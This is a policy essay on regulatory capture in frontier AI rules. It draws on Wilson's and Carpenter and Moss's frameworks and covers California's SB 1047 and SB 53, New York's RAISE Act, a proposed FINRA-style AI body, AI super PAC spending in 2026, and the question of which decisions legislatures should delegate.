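In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that no single theory explains every rule. He sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many.

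| | Benefits spread over many | Benefits concentrated on a few |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs spread over many** | Majoritarian politics: neither side has much reason to organise | Client politics: the winners organise and the losers hardly notice |
| **Costs concentrated on a few** | Entrepreneurial politics: the losers organise, so the rule needs a scandal or a skilled advocate | Interest-group politics: both sides organise |

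Capture is most likely under client politics, where officials hear from only one side.

A transparency duty like California's falls under entrepreneurial politics, because a few developers bear the compliance costs and the public benefits. Such a rule is hard to pass. Once it has passed, public attention usually fades while the developers' lawyers stay involved, so the main danger is lax enforcement.

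A licence starts with the same politics but can shift to client politics after officials have issued the first licences. The holders then gain protection from competitors, while customers each pay a little more and companies that never entered the market can't complain. Stigler's example of the airlines is similar.

Restricting open-weight models would set closed developers, who would gain, against open developers and chip sellers, who would lose. The industry letter of July 2026 showed how quickly the losers can organise. If a regulator quietly favoured closed developers, Nvidia would soon object. University researchers would lose too, but they have far less money for lobbying and would partly rely on companies to make their case.

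The fourth premise is therefore more plausible for licences than for open-weight restrictions. In this grid, insulating the regulator matters less than whether anyone has a reason to watch it on the losers' behalf.

### Strict rules and weak rules

A captured regulator may impose strict rules that keep competitors out, as in Stigler's theory and the strategy of raising rivals' costs. It may also write weak rules, or barely enforce strict ones, to spare the companies it oversees. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls this second form "corrosive capture".

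Critics can explain any outcome as capture if they call a demanding test a barrier to entry and an easy one a favour to industry. A claim of capture is testable only if the critic says in advance which companies would gain and what rule those companies would want.

A former congressional staffer interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) said that large companies may want the law to require what they already do. They then avoid new compliance costs, while their competitors have to spend money to reach the same level.

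### How to tell capture from agreement

A regulator may agree with a company because the company is right. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Carpenter and David Moss set a fairly high standard of proof. Someone who alleges capture should

1. state what the public interest required, in a form that others can challenge;
2. show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
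3. show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of the change.

Suppose a regulator shortens its safety review from 90 days to 30 after meeting developers who pushed for the change. This may not be capture, because 30 days may be enough. If the regulator's own testers found almost everything by day 20, the developers probably had a good argument. The evidence of capture would be strong if the testers usually found dangerous abilities in the second month and managers overruled them.

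Honest agreement is more likely if outside experts with nothing to gain support the same rule, or if the rule hurts the company that proposed it. It is less likely if a company supports a rule in public but privately asks officials to weaken it, which Wei and colleagues say many AI companies have done.

Proof of capture still wouldn't show that the public would be better off without the regulator. Carpenter and Moss distinguish regulation that industry influence has made worse than no regulation from regulation that is merely less useful than it should be. If a captured agency catches only half of the dangerous models, abolishing it would let that half through too.

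Metcalf (2025) warns in *AI & Society* that companies could capture AI safety rules. The warning is useful to people designing a regulator, but it can't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, which requires evidence of what a regulator has done.

### What AI policy experts reported

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts, most of them American, from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. The table lists the channels of industry influence that the experts most often called important.

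| Channel | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would help China win an AI race |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with policymakers |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories that also need companies' computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of a model or its training data |
| Status | 7 | Treating people who build AI as the only ones who understand its risks |
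| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

Only four experts named donations and gifts, which play a large part in Stigler's account. Experts more often named channels that affect what officials know and which problems they think about.

Most of the experts worried about weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. One of them thought developers weren't yet trying to do this because they hadn't turned their models into successful products, a reason that no longer applies in 2026.

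These interviews can't show how much any channel changed a rule. Experts in 15 interviews thought agenda-setting mattered, but Wei and colleagues had shown them a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. The sample was not random and included nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. No frontier AI rules were yet in force, so there was no enforcement to study.

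Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They also named 14 goals for regulation, from preventing harm to encouraging innovation. With so little agreement on what the public interest requires, even the first part of Carpenter and Moss's standard is hard to meet.

### The proposal for an AI version of FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. It writes and enforces rules for the more than 3,000 member firms that fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in July 2026.

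In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that the industry provide most of the money. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The rules would cover open and closed models from any country but exempt those below the frontier.

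The body would set and regularly update the minimum benchmark scores a model needs to count as a frontier model, and so would choose which companies carried the duties. Hassabis also suggests that it could coordinate a slowdown among leading developers if the danger became serious enough. It would hold these large powers while depending on those developers for most of its budget.

The idea soon attracted backers, and *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Block's Jack Dorsey and Box's Aaron Levie among them. Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, thought it was a good starting point. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a government version under the SEC. The administration circulated a draft executive order, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI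 Regulator Stalls*.

FINRA's record gives some reason for doubt. Kahn cites SLCG, a consultancy that examined FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". FINRA labelled none in the first year, although SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. SLCG may not be neutral, because it advises law firms that handle securities disputes. But a former FINRA enforcement chief also criticized FINRA. He thought its fines were too low and said some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. Both complaints suggest weak enforcement rather than barriers against competitors.

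An AI body modeled on FINRA would also lack FINRA's legal basis. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, point out that FINRA enforces statutes Congress has built up over nearly a century, and that courts have tied its legitimacy to supervision by the SEC. American courts do not let a private body bind companies unless a government agency approves its rules. Without a new statute, an AI body could test models that companies volunteered, but it would have no clear power to stop a release. FINRA also offers little precedent for stopping releases, since it has little role in approving new investment products, as TNW's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary* notes.

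A statute could provide these powers and guard against capture. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026), who had proposed such a body in April, would let a supervising agency veto the body's rules and write new ones if the body failed to act. Most of the body's board members would be independent of the industry. The agency would also decide which developers had to join, because established companies would otherwise set the membership criteria to suit themselves. Thomas would collect the body's budget from providers of computing power, who would pass the cost on to all their customers, so that no single developer could threaten to withhold money.

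These safeguards would help, though probably not enough on their own. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from industry, and critics still consider FINRA too lenient. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) recommends that no money from AI companies fund work on defining "safe." It compares an industry-funded regulator to the credit rating agencies before 2008, which collected fees from the companies whose bonds they rated.

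A private body is attractive partly because the president can't dismiss its board. Since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House (Gadinis, 2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*). Even an agency's informal independence can be fragile. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre, the successor to CAISI, have been reporting informally to a White House office.

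Anyone who wants to insulate a new federal AI regulator from politicians may therefore have to build it outside the government. Its source of funding then matters more, because a private body without public money usually has to raise money from the industry. Gadinis thinks accounting shows a way to limit the industry's control. In 2001 the main international accounting body cut its ties to the profession that had created it. The people who set its standards gave up their jobs at accounting firms and took salaries from a separate foundation.

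### Whether large companies want regulation

People who expect capture to produce strict rules often say established companies want regulation because it protects them. The leading AI developers did call for regulation in 2026, but they preferred different regulators. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's industry-funded body with the federal agency Dario Amodei had proposed in June and with Altman's American-led international forum.

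Other large companies opposed the plan. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, spoke to President Trump about it in August. Politico reported two accounts of the call, according to TNW. A senior White House official said that Zuckerberg opposed the regulator. Another person said that Zuckerberg didn't ask Trump to change position, but wanted anyone appointed to the body to share the president's preference for light regulation. In public, Zuckerberg argued that delaying a model by even a month would risk America's lead over China.

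Duprey (2026) reports in *Gang of 3* that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk and Zuckerberg separately told Trump that the body would entrench OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The administration then dropped the idea, according to *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜* (정, 2026), a Korean account of Wall Street Journal reporting. The companies had divided similarly in May, when OpenAI supported an executive order on reviewing new models and Musk and Zuckerberg helped to stop it, as Semafor reported.

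The split shows that a company's commercial position is a better guide than its size to whether it wants regulation. Meta took in about $61 billion in a single quarter of 2026 and Nvidia about $96 billion, so both could easily have paid for the tests. But Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone and has little to gain from slower releases. Meta and SpaceX would have had to follow standards shaped largely by the companies they were trying to catch.

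It is more accurate to make the narrower claim that companies with the best models tend to support testing them, while their challengers and suppliers tend to resist it. Even this claim doesn't fit Microsoft neatly, since it praised Hassabis's plan and also signed the letter against restricting open-weight models. Musk went from praise in July to opposition by September, but SpaceX's commercial interests are very unlikely to have reversed in two months. He may have disliked the details of the government's version.

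Both groups took positions that suit their interests, so neither position shows whether the plan was good. Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk were also warning about a kind of capture. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies that make such accusations when it benefits them, but a self-interested warning can still be correct.

If the leading developers hoped to use the body against their competitors, they failed. The companies that wanted less regulation got their way, which is closer to what most of the experts had feared in 2024. Two parts of Carpenter and Moss's standard are fairly easy to meet, because the companies acted and policy moved in their direction. The remaining part requires showing that the public needed this particular body, which its critics on both sides doubted. The companies persuaded an elected president, so the episode doesn't support the claim that insulated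 regulators are easier to influence.

### Dependence on developers for technical knowledge

A regulator can come to share developers' views without anyone lobbying or lying to it. Suppose a company runs ten tests of whether its model helps people make a biological weapon, and two suggest that it does. The company's scientists honestly believe those two were badly designed, so they send the regulator the other eight. A regulator with its own experts could ask about the missing tests and repeat them. Without such experts, officials might approve a dangerous model.

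Testers' dependence on companies for access increases the risk of capture. Testers today see unreleased models only when a company agrees, under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A tester who publishes harsh findings may reasonably worry about not being invited back. The body Hassabis proposes would also start by consulting the leading laboratories on its tests, though he wants it to develop its own secret tests later so that developers can't train their models to pass them.

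Carpenter and Moss would not call this capture unless the industry meant to steer the regulator, but the public could end up with the same weak rule either way. The two problems need different remedies, because publishing a list of lobbyists' meetings doesn't help an official who can't judge what the engineers in those meetings are saying.

Hiring experts is expensive but affordable. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, so a staff of 60 would cost about $60 million a year, a tiny fraction of what a leading developer spends on computing. Government pay scales are a bigger obstacle than the total cost, which is one reason Thomas prefers a private body.

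Many suitable people have also worked for the companies they would regulate. Some experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about this "revolving door", in which officials may go easy on a past or future employer. The Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Excluding former employees of AI companies removes one source of bias, but also many of the people who could tell when a company's tests were incomplete.

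Legislators have the same problem, usually with fewer technical staff. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue about technical details because they know far more about them. A specialist regulator at least has a chance to catch up. Gadinis recounts that Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch, found a way around its safeguards that worked across many kinds of request, and published the result. The institute had the staff to find the flaw, but it still needed OpenAI to provide the model.

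## How elected legislatures and executives have handled these stakes

The risk of capture is a reason to keep decisions away from regulators only if elected politicians are harder to capture. California offers some of the best evidence because its legislators wrote frontier AI rules in both 2024 and 2025, and their staff recorded much of what changed.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 was much stricter than the law California eventually adopted. Before training a large model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol that included a way to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and an outside auditor would have checked its compliance. Companies that rent out computing clusters would have had to assess whether a customer meant to train a covered model. A new Board of Frontier Models could have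 changed which models the law covered through regulation.

The penalties were also much larger. According to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)*, a developer whose model caused deaths or damage could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. If that computing cost $1 billion, the maximum penalties would have been $100 million and $300 million. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

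CSIS reports that SB 1047 met significant industry pushback and that its shutdown requirement was among the most controversial parts. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and gave two main reasons. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even basic functions if a large system performed them.

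SB 53 dealt with the second complaint by replacing most of the duties with disclosure, but it did little about the first. Legislators kept the compute threshold and added a revenue threshold, so the heavier duties fell on even fewer companies. Newsom signed the bill, even though his veto message, taken at face value, pointed to a different law. Missing a dangerous small model may matter less in a law that mostly requires disclosure, but either bill could give the public a false sense of security.

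### Who asked for what in 2025

More than 50 organisations registered support for SB 53, including labour unions, AI safety groups and the University of California. Anthropic was the only frontier developer among them. Nine business and technology groups opposed the bill or wanted it amended. The committee wrote that legislators then narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". The table shows some of the changes.

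| Provision | Earlier version of SB 53 | Version of September 5, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Optional; developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue above which heavier duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees only |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Public | Confidential summaries for the state's emergency office |

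Carpenter and Moss's test for capture starts with a statement of what the public interest required. In California, the expert report that Newsom commissioned after his veto came close to providing one. The committee noted that the audit requirement matched the report's emphasis on independent evaluation. When legislators dropped the requirement, they moved away from the report's advice and towards the bill's opponents. This doesn't prove capture, because legislators may have doubted that competent auditors would exist by 2030 or feared another veto. But if an unelected regulator had done the same, critics would probably have called it capture.

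The revenue threshold is harder to explain as a favour to big business. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued that the law should be based on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. They cited DeepSeek and quoted the expert report's warning against general measures of company size. Legislators raised the threshold anyway, which protected newer companies, since a company with $300 million in revenue escaped the heavier duties.

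Anthropic praised that exemption. It also told legislators that the law would formalise what it and other leading developers already did, and that without a law, companies might cut back on safety to compete. A company can sincerely want a common rule for this reason and also benefit from a rule that costs it almost nothing to follow.

SB 53 also included some redistribution. It set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access to computing power, because universities can't afford research on the scale that large developers can. Legislators told the consortium to try to place the cluster within the University of California, which was listed as a supporter of the bill. They also made the whole project depend on funding they had not yet approved.

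The public had little time to examine the final changes. The amended text is dated September 5, and the committee held its hearing on September 11. The committee's staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The Senate's 37 to 0 vote and the committee's earlier 10 to 0 vote came before the latest amendments.

Supporters of audits later succeeded in Illinois, which made audits compulsory in 2026. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that California itself will soon designate and oversee independent organisations that verify AI risks.

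### The rewriting of New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December. An early version required outside evaluations of models, but CSIS reports that legislators removed this requirement after fierce opposition. A California committee described the bill as setting fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. The amended law lowers those limits to $1 million and $3 million. It also drops the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, a change that mostly helped open-weight developers.

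New York governors often sign a bill once legislative leaders have agreed to amend it the following year, so much of the bargaining can happen after public debate has ended. Legislators still had to vote on the amended text in 2026, and anyone can compare it with the original. But neither text shows who asked for each change or what reasons they gave.

CSIS finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while laws close to existing industry practice passed. One explanation is industry influence, and another is that legislators who knew little about a new technology preferred duties that companies had already shown they could meet. Illinois's audit requirement is an exception, though no other state had such a requirement take effect at the same time.

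### Campaign money in 2026

Companies can also try to change who sits in the legislature. Super PACs are American campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) cites figures that put spending by AI-focused super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats before the November 2026 midterms. That is a record for the industry but equals only about 18 hours of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure.

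Most of the money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who together gave $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million, and WYSU (2026) reports that Anthropic pledged $20 million to a related non-profit in February. Anthropic has stipulated that the non-profit can't use the company's money for elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

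This was partly a contest between developers, and the two sides were closer on policy than their advertising suggested. An article on Rep. Lieu's official website reports that both sides support some guardrails and disagree most about whether federal law should override state laws.

The biggest fight between the super PACs Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future helped defeat an author of a safety law, but the candidate who beat him was not an opponent of such laws.

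The table gives results from competitive races in November, with sums from Sataua's report. Leading the Future's Republican arm shared the South Carolina spending with a super PAC that supports data centres.

| Race | Candidate | Backer and sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (Republican) | Leading the Future and a second group, $4.8 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
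| Montana, 1st District | Aaron Flint (Republican) | Leading the Future, $590,000 | Lost |
| Florida, 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Leading the Future, $260,000 | Won |
| Florida, 25th District | Scott Singer (Republican) | Public First, $857,000 | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Public First, $274,000 | Won |

Spending didn't reliably win seats for either side, and in South Carolina it may have hurt Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans backed by either network lost, but it was a good year for Democrats, so the results are weak evidence of voters' views on frontier AI rules.

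The networks also had aims beyond winning contested seats. Sledge calculates that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Stan reports that Leading the Future put most of its roughly $10 million of general-election money into safe seats. Spending on a candidate who will win anyway may earn the networks a friendly hearing later. Attacks can also influence politicians other than their targets. A state legislator who saw $8.1 million spent against Bores might decide not to sponsor a safety bill, and no election filing would record that decision.

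Some legislators persisted despite political pressure. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. He then campaigned against AI money and won his race in June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the midterms, so legislators elsewhere have reason to expect more spending.

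### The restrictions of June 2026

The elected executive moved much faster than any legislature, and its policy changed direction several times. In May the White House invited the heads of five AI companies to watch President Trump sign an order on reviewing new models. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts how a few last-minute calls stopped the signing, even though the order claimed no mandatory authority. On June 2 Trump signed a voluntary version, which stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

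Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Officials had given the company only verbal evidence of the supposed way to bypass Fable's safeguards. RANE (2026) says the information reportedly came from Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that also sells its own models. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all releases of frontier models.

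The department lifted the controls on June 30 after a review, as Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The Commerce Secretary did this in a letter to the company. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile.

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model on June 26 only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8. For those 12 days, companies in the group could use the new model while competitors outside it could not. That was a small choice about who would benefit, and nobody outside the talks could object to it beforehand.

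The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a government request is hardly voluntary when it comes two weeks after the government forced a competitor's models offline. The left-leaning think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that a president could use the same secret process to favour a political ally or a company in which his family had invested. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) also warns of retaliation. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, which made retaliation easy to suspect, and the suspicion was hard to dispel without published evidence.

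Executives at some frontier developers that had wanted less regulation told Politico that they now wanted a formal system, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). Complying with a published rule costs money, but companies can plan for the expense.

### Presidential regulation

Legal scholars had described this way of governing before the June restrictions. In *Presidential Regulation* (2025), Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman identify three features of it:

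1. The president acts on his own powers, which come from the constitution or from statutes that delegate to him directly.
2. Courts review the result less strictly than they would an agency's rule.
3. The president can skip procedures that bind agencies. The Administrative Procedure Act, which usually makes an agency publish a proposed rule and consider comments, does not apply to him.

Meyer and Sitaraman do not blame just one party, and their examples include rules President Biden created for AI developers. They expect the practice to grow because Congress is often deadlocked, theories of strong presidential power have gained support on both left and right, and the Supreme Court has made ambitious agency rules harder to defend. Judges also defer heavily to presidents on foreign affairs and national security, and a president can connect much of the economy to either. Meyer and Sitaraman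 consider the outcome less transparent, accountable and stable than legislation or ordinary agency rules.

Ramzanali and Lenhart apply this criticism to the June restrictions. It doesn't fit them exactly, because Meyer and Sitaraman distinguish a president's own rules from cases where he directs an agency, and here the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic. But Congress has exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so the department could act with almost as little procedure as a president.

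The best argument for such powers is that they can be used quickly. If Fable 5 really had given attackers a dangerous new tool, taking it offline within hours would have prevented harm that no legislature could have stopped in time. That argument supports a quick first order more than it supports leaving the reasons unpublished for 18 days. The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily if it disclosed the restriction and if courts and Congress could overturn it.

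### The White House Accord

By autumn the administration had turned to written commitments. In *What's In A Name?* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on September 29. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month later.

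The six include both sides of the summer's dispute over an industry-funded regulator. They do not include Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, Mistral or any small start-up, university or consumer group. Companies outside the accord avoid its burdens for now. But if customers or officials come to treat its standards as the mark of a safe developer, those companies will have to meet standards that larger competitors were better placed to influence.

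The accord is quicker than legislation. It gives companies three months to hire an auditor, while the Illinois audit requirement starts about eighteen months after the governor signed it. But the Illinois Attorney General can enforce that requirement in court. A company that breaks a voluntary commitment mainly risks the president's displeasure. That may be a strong deterrent after June, but how strong depends on the president and the company.

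### Public votes and private bargains

California's legislature and the White House are both elected, but the reasons for leaving distributive choices to elected bodies apply much more strongly to the legislature. One reason is that voters can remove the people who made the choice. Californians can look up how their legislators voted on SB 53 and read whom the law exempts. Americans can vote against Trump's party, though he can't run again himself. But they can hardly judge a restriction when they don't know the evidence for it or what the company offered to have it lifted.

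Another reason is that the losers can argue their case in public. They could in California, though they had only a few days to respond to the last amendments. In June they could argue only in private, after the decision. That suits a company whose chief executive can get a meeting at the White House, but a start-up would have found it harder to get a hearing.

The losers should also be able to try again. Supporters of audits did so openly, in other states and then in California. Private talks have the advantage of speed, and Anthropic got its restrictions reversed much sooner than a legislature could have repealed a law. But the reversal set no standard for the next company to rely on.

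Elected bodies also disagree with one another. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 and dropped it. That December, Trump ordered a task force to challenge such laws in court. Someone who believes elected politicians should make these choices still has to say whether that means California's government or the federal government, and the answer largely determines whether Leading the Future or Public First gets the policies it spent money to promote.

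The record complicates the claim about capture. Legislators weakened their bills under pressure from industry, and a president dropped a proposed regulator after a few executives objected. This shows that industry can influence elected politicians, but not that they are easier to influence than an insulated agency, since America has no such agency for frontier AI. Europe's Commission is more insulated, but the comparison is also imperfect because the text of the AI Act doesn't require outside evaluations.

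An ordinary American agency, even one that voters can't remove, usually has to publish a proposed rule, answer comments and defend its reasons in court. It would therefore have opened its decision to more public argument than the elected executive did in June, though voters would have had less power to remove the people who made it. A statute passed after open hearings can allow both public argument and removal by voters.

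## Which decisions a legislature can keep and which it can delegate

A legislature can't score a model's biology tests itself, so it has to delegate some decisions. The argument against delegation is therefore useful only if legislators can tell which decisions involve choosing who gains and who loses.

### Seven decisions in a frontier AI regime

For each decision in the table, assume that the legislature has already made the other six.

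| Decision | Remaining discretion over winners and losers | Sensible place for it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable level of risk | Large: a stricter level blocks more models, and a looser one exposes the public to more danger | Legislature |
| Which developers carry the duties | Large: a small change can add or release a whole group of companies | Legislature names the group; an agency can update the figure |
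| Exemptions for small or open-weight developers | Large: each exemption favours a group | Legislature |
| Test methods | Moderate: some methods are harder on certain kinds of model | Agency, with instructions on what sort of attacker to imitate |
| Whether a given model passes | Small, though one company may lose a great deal | Agency, with a right of appeal |
| Penalties | Moderate: a formula settles the limits, but not whom to pursue | Legislature sets the formula; a court or agency sets the sum |
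| Compensation | Large over who receives it, small over the amounts | Legislature names the recipients; an agency does the calculation |

The level of risk matters most because it can settle much of the rest. Suppose a statute forbids any model that adds more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack. Testers measure how much more often novices complete a weapon-building exercise with a model's help. If experts estimate that each extra percentage point of success adds 1 in 50,000 to the yearly chance, the pass mark is

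(1 ÷ 10,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 50,000) = 5 percentage points.

The agency found the mark by measurement and arithmetic. If the statute had required only "acceptable" risk, the agency could have chosen 2 points or 10, and so decided whether a company whose model scored 6 could sell it. The expert estimate is the weak part of this method. If other experts estimated that the added danger was ten times higher, the mark would fall to half a point. Even if the agency must use a panel's median estimate, whoever appoints the panel has some influence over the result.

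An official who compares a model's test score with a fixed threshold has almost no discretion. But scores vary from one run to the next, so an official who can grant retests can favor one company over another. Giving every developer the same number of attempts removes most of that power.

Penalty formulas also favour some companies. The EU's maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3% of turnover, and the two are equal at a turnover of

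€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million.

A provider with €100 million in turnover could therefore lose 15% of it, while a very large provider could lose at most 3%. Legislators made that choice when they wrote the formula. They left the enforcer to decide whom to investigate, and an enforcer that pursued only open-weight developers would favour closed ones.

Legislators can therefore separate these decisions only partly. But when their instructions determine who loses, the lenient reading of Tucker's criterion allows an agency to make the decision.

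### Who may move the compute threshold

The EU AI Act, California's SB 1047 and California's SB 53 each treat changes to the compute threshold differently.

The EU delegates the figure to the European Commission with a short instruction. The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art", for instance because algorithms or hardware have improved. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold and better hardware is a reason to raise it, so the Commission would have to decide which matters more, and therefore which companies to cover.

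Elected politicians keep some control over the powers they delegate. Under *Article 97* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission must consult experts from each member state before it adopts a delegated act. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. Either can also revoke the delegated power at any time.

Under the vetoed bill in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), California's Government Operations Agency would have issued new compute thresholds every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and a nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve them. The governor would have appointed five members, including one from the open-source community and one from the AI industry. The Speaker of the Assembly and a Senate committee would have appointed two each. Members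 could not have taken instructions or held a financial interest in a company the board regulated. But whoever appointed them could have dismissed them at will, so the board would have been much less insulated than a central bank.

The agency could not have changed the bill's other test, a minimum training cost of $100 million, as the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech notes. Suppose an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Then $100 million buys

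($100 million ÷ $2) × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

If the agency had lowered the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, the law would still not have covered models below 7.2 × 10²⁵. The agency had much more freedom to raise the threshold, so the legislature would have let it exempt many companies from the law but add very few.

In *SB 1047*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says its proposed amendments added a power to update the definition. A year later, legislators dropped a similar power from SB 53 and kept only yearly recommendations from the California Department of Technology. The department took public comments until June 1, 2026, and plans to publish them with the senders' names. Where a federal law or regulation defines the same terms, the department must follow that definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow.

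| | EU AI Act | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | State agency, with the board's approval | Legislature and governor |
| Likely time from proposal to change | Three to six months | Within a yearly cycle | About a year |
| Source of expertise | AI Office and national experts | Agency staff and a board that includes AI specialists | Department's report and public comments |
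| How elected politicians can stop a change | Object, or revoke the power | Dismiss board members or pass a new law | Do nothing |

A recommendation made on January 1, 2027, and followed by an ordinary bill would probably take effect in January 2028. Algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. At that rate, about 6 × 10²⁵ operations would achieve what had taken 10²⁶ a year earlier.

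But an official who can act quickly won't necessarily do so. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. The figure was still 10²⁵ in late July. By then, the legislature had moved faster on other parts of the Act, which the European Parliament and Council amended through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) less than eight months after the Commission proposed the changes.

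The EU has a modest advantage in expertise. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Staff who test models can notice that small ones have become dangerous, probably before legislators do. However, Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to be ready to replace the measure used for a threshold as well as the number. California's legislature can abandon training compute altogether, whereas SB 1047's agency could only have changed the number.

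SB 53 makes it easiest to hold someone responsible for a change, because nothing changes unless legislators vote. In the EU, an amendment can take effect simply because legislators don't object. A legislature could get some of the advantages of both approaches by requiring itself to vote on each recommendation within 60 days. Its members would have to take a public position, and most of the delay would disappear.

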